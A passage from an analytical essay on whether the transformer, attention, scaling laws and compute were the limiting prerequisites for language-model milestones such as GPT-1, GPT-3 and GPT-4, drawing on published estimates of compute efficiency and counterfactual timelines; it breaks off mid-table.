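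The ranges are less wide when converted to years of compute growth. A 485-fold gain equals 4.4 years of growth, and a 35,860-fold gain equals 7.4. The wider range runs from 2 to 10.3 years, which is still too wide to be much use. The transformer and the scaling recipe together accounted for most of the gain in all these cases, so that conclusion is more certain than the estimate of the total gain.

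I think the choice of LSTM is a more serious problem. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM with a single layer and left out later variants. They chose one layer because it beat two in their own tests, and earlier work had found the same in small models. But they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Better LSTM settings might have narrowed the gap or changed its slope.

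A plain LSTM is also the wrong comparison for a question about timing. By 2020, researchers without the transformer would surely have had something better, so a gap of 77 overstates the loss in that respect. But it also leaves out a difficulty that would have made the loss larger. An LSTM reads text one step at a time, so a laboratory that tried to compensate with 77 times as much calculation might not have been able to spread the work over enough chips to finish in a reasonable time.

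Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain in a way that partly avoids the first problem. They used the training compute reported in the original transformer paper, which compares the new design with the best translation systems of the day. One of those systems needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while a small transformer that did at least as well needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸. Another comparison, between a larger transformer and a group of convolutional networks, gave a gain of about 50. They put the overall gain at 20 to 50, which equals 2.1 to 2.8 years of compute growth at the historical rate. The estimate is rough because it relies on one task and on compute figures that the transformer's inventors calculated for competing systems. Still, it agrees fairly well with the 2.9 years from Ho and colleagues' figure and the 3.1 years from Gundlach and colleagues'.

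Their own experiments give weaker support. The researchers divided ideas into "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale. They tested some of each on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Idea | Their label | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
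| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Sparse attention, in which each position draws on only some of the others, made the smaller model much less efficient and the larger one slightly less efficient. Multi-query attention, which shares part of the attention calculation to save memory, showed a similar pattern. Sanderson and colleagues take this as confirmation of their scheme. But neither idea was yet worthwhile in the larger model, and the gains from the supposedly independent ideas fell considerably. The experiments used only two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, well short of full training, so it is hard to tell a real trend from an accident of the set-up. Sanderson and colleagues also didn't test the transformer against an LSTM.

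The label can also be wrong, as it may be for mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues gave the technique a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that growth takes about 17 months to match a gain of 7 and just over two years to match a gain of 20, compared with six months for a gain of 2.

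### Finding an idea and profiting from it

A laboratory needs compute to reach the milestone, but researchers also need it to find the idea, since they have to run experiments to see whether it works. This second need is a separate arrow in the graph, from compute to the idea, and usually involves a different amount of compute.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 ideas. He took the ideas from the published descriptions of two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and of their predecessors. For each idea, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

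| Idea | Year | Compute used in the paper's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting words into pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Chinchilla scaling recipe | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several words ahead | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP |

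The transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 7,500 times the compute used for the whole transformer paper. Compute growing 4.1-fold a year would take more than six years to increase that much, but compute for language models grew faster, and the actual gap was three years. The compute needed to find the transformer was therefore available well before the compute needed to get the most out of it.

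Barnett then asked how many of the 36 ideas researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow the discovery of new methods dramatically.

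The two limits would not have ruled out the same ideas. Nine of the 36 used almost no calculation, mostly because they were ways of doing the same arithmetic more efficiently and a short test was enough, but some of those nine needed a lot of hardware. Testing one method of spreading training over many chips took the equivalent of nearly 480 H100s, so it passes the limit on calculation but fails the limit on hardware. The graph should have an arrow from a large cluster of chips to ideas like this, even though the experiments used hardly any FLOP.

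Barnett's figures could be too low as a measure of the compute discovery requires, because they leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the idea built on, and later work to check that it held up in larger models. They could also be too high, because they show what researchers used when they had plenty of compute, and people with less would probably have run smaller tests. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, hundreds of times less than the original paper used, but they knew what they were looking for and had years of advice on how to train transformers.

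The catalogue also covers only ideas that worked and that two groups of developers chose to use. So it can't show how many good ideas researchers abandoned after testing them only in models too small to benefit. If Sanderson and colleagues' results are typical, researchers could have abandoned sparse attention this way, since anyone who tested it only on the smaller model would have concluded that it nearly doubled the computing power needed for training.

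When an idea helps only at large scale, compute can be a prerequisite for discovering it as well as for reaching the milestone. Suppose the benefit appears only above 10²⁰ FLOP, and research groups can't run experiments of that size until month 30. If somebody proposes the idea in month 10, the test fails and nobody adopts it, and proposing it in month 4 wouldn't help. If an idea already helps in small models, researchers can confirm that it works as soon as they think of it, but they may then wait years for the compute that makes it valuable.

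Barnett found that, among ideas that used a significant amount of calculation, the compute per paper grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the typical figure would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. But the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing twice as fast, so the experiments behind a new idea have taken up a shrinking share of the largest laboratories' compute. For university groups and small companies, whose budgets may not grow 2.5-fold a year, compute is more likely to determine when, or whether, they can test an idea.

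## Whether attention and the transformer gated large language models

The transformer came nearly three years after attention. In September 2014, three researchers added attention to a recurrent network that translated sentences. In June 2017, a team at Google introduced the transformer, which used attention without recurrence. If attention had been invented earlier, the transformer would not necessarily have come earlier too.

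The main milestone is the publication of a language model that, given only a few examples in its prompt, beats the best specially trained system on an established question-answering test. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached it in May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA. The best earlier system, which had extra training for the task and could look up documents, scored 68.0%.

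A nearer milestone, proposed earlier for BERT, is a pre-trained network that sets records on most of a named set of language tests. OpenAI's GPT-1 reached it in June 2018, four months before BERT, with the best results on 9 of 12 tests.

### What attention added to a recurrent network

Most neural translators of 2013 and 2014 had two parts. An encoder compressed the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. The list had a fixed length, so a 50-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one.

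Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for each source word instead. To write each word of the translation, their decoder went through four steps:

1. It gave every source word a score for its relevance to the next word of the translation.
2. It turned the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It averaged the source words' lists using those weights.
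4. It chose the next word from this average, its own memory and the word it had just written.

The second step uses a formula called softmax, in which sᵢ is the score of word i:

weight of word i = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all source words j)

Three source words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. During training, the network learns how to score words, so nobody has to mark which English word corresponds to which French one.

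Attention raised the network's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the improvement came on long sentences. An older system built from tables of phrases scored 33.3, but with longer training the attention network slightly outscored it on sentences with no unknown words.

The new network was still recurrent, so attention had made it more accurate without making it any easier to train in parallel.

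### Why dropping recurrence suits graphics chips

A recurrent network has to work through a text in order. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that training must then work through it in reverse order to adjust the parameters. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available.

Graphics chips are fast because they do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Developers can make full use of them with a recurrent network by processing many texts in parallel, but long texts take up a lot of memory, which limits how many fit.

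OpenAI ran into this restriction shortly before the transformer appeared. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They updated the model a million times, using stretches of 256 bytes (roughly one character each), so training took 256 million sequential steps over about a month, or roughly 100 a second. They used four graphics chips. More chips would have let them process more reviews at once but would not have reduced the number of sequential steps in each stretch.

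Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the chain. Their transformer relies on self-attention, which means attention between positions in the same text. Each layer does the following for all positions at once:

1. It multiplies the numbers for each position by three learned tables to produce three lists, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It scores each pair of positions by multiplying one position's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding up the results. It then divides the score by the square root of the list's length, which keeps long lists from producing extreme scores.
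3. It turns each position's scores into weights with softmax.
4. It averages the values using those weights, which gives each position its new numbers.

If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, the whole calculation is:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Attention can be calculated for all positions at once, so the computer can do nearly all the work as a few multiplications of large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do best. The transformer runs several such calculations side by side, so that a position can draw on different parts of the text for different purposes, and then passes each position through a small network of its own. Since none of this depends on word order, the designers added numbers that mark each position.

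A language model must also predict each word without seeing it, so the calculation gives later positions a weight of zero. A single pass over a text of 2,048 word pieces, the most GPT-3 could handle, then supplies about 2,000 predictions to learn from. GPT-3 works through 96 layers in order, whatever the length of the text, while an LSTM would need 2,048 steps for a text this long. This advantage applies only to training and reading, because a transformer still has to write one piece at a time.

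Attention compares every pair of positions, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. This drawback hardly mattered for GPT-3. Ignoring constant factors, Vaswani and colleagues' formulas give n²d operations for the comparisons and nd² for a recurrent layer, where n is the number of pieces in the text and d is the length of the list of numbers representing each piece. GPT-3 had n = 2,048 and d = 12,288, so the comparisons took about a sixth as many operations as a recurrent layer would have.

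Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model in 12 hours on eight graphics chips and their larger one in three and a half days. The larger model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, over two points better than any earlier system.

### Drawing the graph back from GPT-3

The dates below are those of publication. Those for the GPT models come from the *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021).

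| Advance | Date | Prerequisites in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Neural sequence-to-sequence translation | 2013–2014 | None |
| Attention in a recurrent translator | September 2014 | Sequence-to-sequence translation |
| Pre-training an LSTM on plain text, then fine-tuning it | 2015 | None |
| Self-attention | 2016 | Attention |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps training stable | July 2016 | None |
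| Transformer | June 2017 | Self-attention, layer normalisation |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Transformer, pre-training |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | GPT-1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | GPT-2, a large cluster of chips |

The transformer came 33 months after attention, but building it took very little of that time. According to Radical Ventures' *Was Linguistic AI Created by Accident*, the eight-person team at Google worked intensely for twelve weeks in the spring of 2017. A team that started when layer normalisation came out in July 2016 might have finished that October.

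Attention therefore had plenty of slack. It had been in print for 22 months when layer normalisation appeared, so publishing it six months sooner would probably not have brought the transformer forward. Earlier publication might have done so if more experience with attention had led somebody to question recurrence sooner, but a graph of published advances can't show that.

Chips don't explain the wait either. The smaller transformer trained in 12 hours, so on chips a quarter as fast it would have taken two days, less than the five days Bahdanau and colleagues spent training their network in 2014. For at least the last eight months of the wait, the missing prerequisite seems to have been the idea that attention could work without recurrence. Most people who used attention in those years combined it with a recurrent network. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed at Google that attention replace recurrence,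 had co-written one of the exceptions, a 2016 paper.

### What OpenAI could do with an LSTM

OpenAI was already trying to teach models general language skills from plain text before the transformer existed. It trained an LSTM on reviews, and one of the network's 4,096 units learned to track whether a review was positive or negative, even though the training data had no sentiment labels. A simple classifier using the network's output scored 91.8% on a standard sentiment test, beating the previous best of 90.2% from a combination of 30 models.

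The researchers also reported a "capacity ceiling". On reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by only a little over one percentage point when they increased the number of labelled examples 10,000-fold. They offered three explanations other than the LSTM reaching its limit: the network had been trained only on product reviews, it worked character by character, and the classifier on top of it was too simple to benefit from so many examples.

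Fourteen months later, OpenAI published GPT-1, a transformer with 117 million parameters, pre-trained on about 7,000 books. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues also tested how the model performed without its main ingredients.

| Version | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| Transformer with pre-training | 74.7 |
| LSTM with pre-training | 69.1 |
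| Transformer without pre-training | 59.9 |

Pre-training mattered more than the transformer, and an LSTM with pre-training easily beat a transformer without it. This supports drawing a separate arrow from pre-training to GPT-1. But pre-training had been available since 2015, so it was not the last prerequisite to arrive.

The transformer contributed more to the milestone than the averages suggest. The full GPT-1 beat the earlier records listed in the same paper on five of the eight tests, while the LSTM version did so on only one. With an LSTM, GPT-1 would have been a respectable result but would not have reached the milestone.

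The comparison was rather unfair to the LSTM, which had a single layer of 2,048 units, while the transformer had 12 layers. Other LSTMs, including ELMo and a fine-tuned model for classifying text, were getting good results in 2018. So a better LSTM might have reached the milestone somewhat later.

### Convolutional networks as a substitute

The closest substitute for the transformer in 2017 was the convolutional network, in which each layer combines a position with its near neighbours. It too can process all positions at once. Google's convolutional ByteNet appeared in late 2016, and Facebook's ConvS2S, which combined convolution with attention, appeared in May 2017, a month before the transformer.

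| English-to-German translator | BLEU | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

These figures come from Vaswani and colleagues, who estimated the compute for the competing systems. ConvS2S beat the recurrent system with less than half the compute, so the field was already moving away from recurrence. The smaller transformer then did clearly better than ConvS2S with about a third of the compute. But on English-to-French, ConvS2S beat the smaller transformer by more than two points, using about 45 times as much compute.

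Convolution has trouble connecting distant words. If each layer covers five neighbouring positions, it takes about 500 layers to connect the two ends of a text of 2,048 pieces. ByteNet spaced the positions further apart in each successive layer, which would reduce the number to five. But information still has to pass through several layers to connect distant words, and Vaswani and colleagues argued that this makes such connections harder to learn.

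Without the transformer, OpenAI could have pre-trained a convolutional network in 2018, and it might well have reached the GPT-1 milestone. There is less reason to think such a network would have reached the GPT-3 milestone, which depends on using examples from anywhere in a long prompt.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

A recurrent network does not have to train one step at a time. Suppose each new memory is just the old memory multiplied by some number, plus the new input, and that neither depends on the old memory:

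m₁ = a₁m₀ + x₁

m₂ = a₂m₁ + x₂ = a₂a₁m₀ + a₂x₁ + x₂

The second line gives m₂ directly from m₀. A computer can merge all the steps into pairs at the same time, then the pairs into fours, and so on, covering 2,048 steps in 11 rounds. An LSTM's new memory depends on the old one in a more complicated way, so its steps don't merge like this.

Several later designs rely on simpler updates of this kind, including the state-space models S4 (2021) and Mamba (2023), RWKV (2023), and the version of xLSTM (2024) that its developers have scaled up. All of them came after GPT-3, so none was available as a substitute for the transformer at the time, but they show that a different route existed.

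The best evidence comes from Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same web text. At every level of compute they tested, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. Their largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, more than a quarter of the estimate for GPT-3, so the comparison needs far less extrapolation than Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with older LSTMs.

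xLSTM's advantage comes from using less compute to combine positions, which leaves more of the compute budget for a larger model. The main comparison used texts of 8,192 pieces, four times GPT-3's limit, and a transformer needs more compute per piece on longer texts. At 2,048 pieces, the advantage would presumably be smaller. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since they developed xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM. They compared it with the design of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, not with transformers that use less compute for attention.

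Even if a recurrent network had matched GPT-3's loss, it might not have matched its abilities. A recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, the problem that led Bahdanau and colleagues to attention. GPT-3 reached its milestone by drawing on examples in its prompt, often dozens of them, and a network could lose some details of those examples while still predicting ordinary text well. Developers have tried to get around this by building hybrids that keep some attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent ones. If these hybrids work, they show that a model needs less attention than GPT-3 had, but not that it can do without attention.

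Someone could plausibly have found these designs in 2017. The arithmetic above is elementary, and the quasi-recurrent network, a partly parallel relative of the LSTM, had been published in November 2016. More people would probably have pursued it if transformers had not worked so well.

But xLSTM also borrows heavily from the transformer. It alternates its memory layers with the same kind of position-by-position network that transformers use, and its developers trained it with a recipe similar to those for large transformers. Without the transformer, recurrent networks would not have had to compete with it, but their developers would also have lacked these lessons. A recurrent substitute good enough for GPT-3 therefore seems possible by about 2020, but unlikely by 2018.

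### The case that the transformer gated GPT-3

The most convincing evidence is how quickly OpenAI changed course. In April 2017, it had the goal, the text and the method of pre-training, but its network, an LSTM, took a month to train. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the journalist Steven Levy reported that Ilya Sutskever, who had co-written the LSTM paper, saw the transformer's value immediately. GPT-1 followed a year after the transformer. If the transformer had been only a convenience, OpenAI would probably have kept enlarging its LSTM for a while.

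GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, released 23 months earlier, and OpenAI made no fundamental change to the design in between. Scaling LSTMs by the same factor would have improved performance much less, since the measured efficiency gap between LSTMs and transformers equals about three years of growth in compute.

The other prerequisites don't seem to have been late. GPT-3 used V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Its main source of text was 41 monthly collections of web pages from 2016 to 2019. Training used less than half of the text that remained after filtering, so OpenAI could have dropped the last 12 collections and still had enough.

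Funding may also have depended on the transformer. Microsoft, which supplied the cluster for GPT-3, announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after GPT-2. If GPT-2 helped persuade Microsoft to invest, an earlier transformer could have made the cluster available earlier too.

### The case that it had slack or near substitutes

GPT-3 came 35 months after the transformer. Once GPT-2 existed, building GPT-3 mostly required a decision to train a much larger model and the money to do it. Other developers had meanwhile trained transformers with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, so the design was not secret.

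In *Scaling hypothesis*, an essay on making models larger, Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of government or commercial budgets. Somebody could have paid for it sooner, but nobody did. If organisations first had to get used to spending so much on a single model, inventing the transformer earlier might not have produced large language models any sooner.

A small team built the transformer in twelve weeks from published parts. Before it came out, at least one rival group had found a way to train in parallel and had combined it with attention in ConvS2S. Without the transformer, another group would probably have tried removing the convolution within the next year or two.

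The evidence about substitutes is convincing, but it is about whether the transformer was necessary and how much a delay would have mattered. It doesn't show that an earlier transformer would have been useless. The 35-month gap is weaker evidence of slack than it looks, because OpenAI spent much of that time building on the transformer through GPT-1 and GPT-2. The transformer therefore very probably gated GPT-1 and probably gated GPT-3, although it wasn't necessary for GPT-1 and may not have been for GPT-3.

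### A year early and a year late

A transformer in June 2016 would have come a month before layer normalisation, so the early case depends on the team finding another way to keep training stable. It also depends on the steps from the transformer to GPT-3 taking as long as they actually did.

The late case assumes that Google's team publishes the transformer in June 2018, a year late, while everyone else is free to work on the problem. Somebody else publishes an equally good design first, in March 2018, nine months after the transformer's actual date. The March date is a guess, based on how little work the transformer took and on the lack of any known rival with a finished version.

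GPT-1 is the simpler case because almost everything it needed besides the transformer dates from 2016 or earlier. If the transformer had arrived a year earlier, GPT-1 would probably have come 9 to 12 months sooner. A year's delay to the transformer would have set GPT-1 back by up to nine months, and by less if a convolutional network or a better LSTM had reached the milestone first.

Whether attention and the transformer gated GPT-3 depends mainly on what determined when the money and the computing cluster became available. The weights in the table are rough judgements.

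| Money and cluster for GPT-3 | Weight | Transformer a year early | Transformer a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have come a year sooner, following earlier results | 40% | 12 months sooner | 9 months later |
| Could have come at most 6 months sooner | 40% | 6 months sooner | 9 months later |
| Had a fixed date, with 4 months of slack for the transformer | 20% | No change | 5 months later |
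| Weighted average | | 7 months sooner | 8 months later |

The two averages are similar but depend on different assumptions. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the first row to the third reduces the gain from an early transformer by 2.4 months and the loss from a late one by only 0.8. The late case also depends heavily on when the substitute would have appeared. The average delay to GPT-3 would have been about two months if a rival had been only three months behind Google, and about 11 months if nobody had found an equally good design within the year.

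## Whether scaling recipes gated larger models

People often speak of scaling as one idea that OpenAI believed in before everyone else did. A prerequisite graph needs four nodes for it, because the parts became usable at different times and had different substitutes:

- the finding that a language model's loss falls predictably as its size, training text and compute grow
- the scaling recipe, which divides the compute between size and text
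- the engineering that lets many chips train one model
- the willingness to pay for such a run.

The milestones are GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, and GPT-4, which it trained in 2022 with roughly 60 times the compute.

### The finding that loss is predictable

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported the finding first. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues measured how error fell with more data in vision, language and speech, and found the same kind of smooth curve, a power law, across a large set of experiments. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) also modelled how error depends on data and model size together.

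Four months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI did the same for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Some of the trends spanned a more than ten-million-fold range. By their fit, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts it by about 11%.

The general finding had therefore been published 29 months before GPT-3, and several groups were close to the version for language models. OpenAI had its own version before its January 2020 paper came out, since Kaplan and Tom Brown worked on both that paper and GPT-3. Publishing any of these papers six months earlier would probably not have made GPT-3 arrive sooner unless it had changed someone's mind about spending money.

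### Two rules for dividing compute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about six operations per parameter per token:

C = 6ND

On a fixed budget, doubling the model therefore halves the text. Kaplan and colleagues proposed:

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, each 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With ten times the compute, the model should then be about 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

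Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. All three methods indicated that model and text should grow about equally, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the first formula gives C = 120N², so:

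N = √(C / 120)

DeepMind's language model Gopher had a training budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 6,670 petaflop/s-days. Since 6,670^0.73 is about 620, Kaplan's rule gives 800 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute to train on 120 billion tokens. For the same budget, Hoffmann's rule gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

To compare the splits, you can use the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs:

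loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. The table uses E = 1.817 and the other corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues.

| Split of Gopher's budget | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss |
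|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.03 | 0.19 | 2.04 |
| Gopher as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Hoffmann's rule | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

DeepMind tested the last row by training a model with those values, called Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%, although training the two models took the same compute.

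### Why Kaplan's rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their result differed from Kaplan's because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. The table gives the power of C with which the best model size grew on one of the paper's two datasets.

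| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with no decay in the learning rate | 0.50 |

Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the published 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size. Leaving out the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into predictions, distorted the compute count most in small models, where it missed up to about 90% of the total. Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models needed extra text just to complete it. Both errors exaggerated how much text small models need relative to large ones. Matching the learning-rate schedule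 to each run hardly mattered, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected it was essential.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the discrepancy mostly to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, because this gave cleaner curves. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, they got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. The two papers weigh the causes differently, but both find that miscounting in small models was a cause and that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause.

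Kaplan's rule conflicted with his separate measurements of overfitting, in which a model learns its training text too closely. Under the rule, the amount of text grows as C^0.27, but the measurements implied that it should grow as C^0.54. Kaplan and colleagues noticed the contradiction and suggested that the laws would break down at 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best performance there.

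Researchers did not need to wait for more compute to find the correct scaling rule. The largest budget that Porian and colleagues compared was about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than the total for the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper. Porian and colleagues knew which answer they were looking for, but it seems that OpenAI or a rival could have found the better rule in 2020 by rechecking the first one.

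### What the better rule would have changed in 2020

If Hoffmann's rule had come out in January 2020 instead of Kaplan's, OpenAI could have spent GPT-3's budget on a model with about 51 billion parameters rather than 175 billion. That model would have had a slightly lower loss and cost less than a third as much to run, but it would have needed about a trillion tokens, over three times what GPT-3 used. OpenAI had left more than half of its filtered web text unused, but it might still have needed more text collections or repeated passes over the text it had. The better rule would therefore have removed much of the slack in GPT-3's text supply.

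The same loss formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute developers could have saved while getting the same loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute needed with a better split | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 61% | 4 months |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 50% | 5 months |
| MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 34% | 8 months |

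The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold a year. These figures also depend on the constants. With the constants Hoffmann's team first published, GPT-3 would have needed about 41% of the compute it used, which raises the saving to between six and seven months.

The 3.7-fold gain given earlier assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and the saving for GPT-3 is smaller. By Kaplan's published constants, GPT-3 should have had about 500 billion parameters. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues regard GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter as close to Kaplan's advice, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many developers used.

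Most of the benefit would have come immediately, as cheaper or better models between 2020 and 2022. Chinchilla's MMLU score of 67.6%, for example, could have come months sooner. Gopher came out in 2021, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla on a slightly different mix of the same text collection, so it could have reached that score with the Gopher run if it had known the rule when it planned Gopher.

As with any efficiency idea, having the rule sooner would not directly bring forward a later milestone if developers would have had it in time anyway. OpenAI hasn't published how it split GPT-4's compute, but if it already knew the better rule when it planned the run, having it two years earlier would have made no direct difference. The earlier rule could still have helped indirectly, because a GPT-3 that cost less than a third as much to run might have attracted paying customers sooner, and OpenAI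 could have spent the revenue on chips.

### Training one model on many chips

*GPT-4 Predictions* gives the V100's standard speed as 14 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would have taken about 700 years to train GPT-3. The chips have a faster mode for this kind of work, but even then a run of reasonable length needs hundreds or thousands of them. GPT-3 was also too large for one chip's memory, because its parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and a V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes.

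The engineering was therefore a real prerequisite, but there is little evidence that it was the last to arrive. Kaplan and colleagues could cite two methods from 2018 for splitting a network among chips, and Microsoft had trained a model with 17 billion parameters before GPT-3. The wrong recipe also made the engineering harder. A model with 51 billion parameters takes up 102 gigabytes and would fit on four chips instead of 11, not counting the extra memory needed for training.

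### The claim that compute set the dates

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, regardless of what anyone chooses. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who catalogued the 36 ideas discussed earlier.) They point to simultaneous inventions, such as the process for smelting aluminium that two people discovered independently in 1886. Their AI example is GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the compute for a model at its level became available only around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 "just two years later".

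The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and the essay ends with a recruitment pitch. If full automation is coming whatever anyone does, a company that speeds it up bears less responsibility for the consequences, so they have a commercial reason to favor that conclusion. The figures are therefore worth checking, though this interest alone doesn't justify dismissing them.

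If the figures are right, having every other prerequisite earlier could have brought GPT-4's training run forward by two years at most, because the chips did not exist before then. That limit covers ideas, engineering and money together, so a single idea would probably have gained much less. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the run took 90 to 100 days, which brings the limit closer to 21 months. The limit applies only to GPT-4's own methods. A more efficient method than OpenAI had in 2022 would have needed less compute, and could have made an equally good model possible before 2020.

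But the same figures imply that compute had slack. If the chips were available in 2020 and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, either something else was missing or the preparation took nearly two years. Getting the chips six months sooner would then have helped only if the preparation could also have started sooner. Barnett and colleagues have therefore found a useful limit on how much time could have been saved by having the other prerequisites earlier, but they haven't shown that compute gated GPT-4.

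It also isn't clear that the gap was two years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it has also estimated the total computing power of the Nvidia AI chips in use each quarter. From these estimates, you can calculate what share of the chips a 95-day run would have needed if they ran at a third of their top speed.

| Quarter | Nvidia computing power in use (FLOP per second) | Share needed for GPT-4 | Share needed for GPT-3 |
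|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2018 | 6.8 × 10¹⁸ | 108% | 1.7% |
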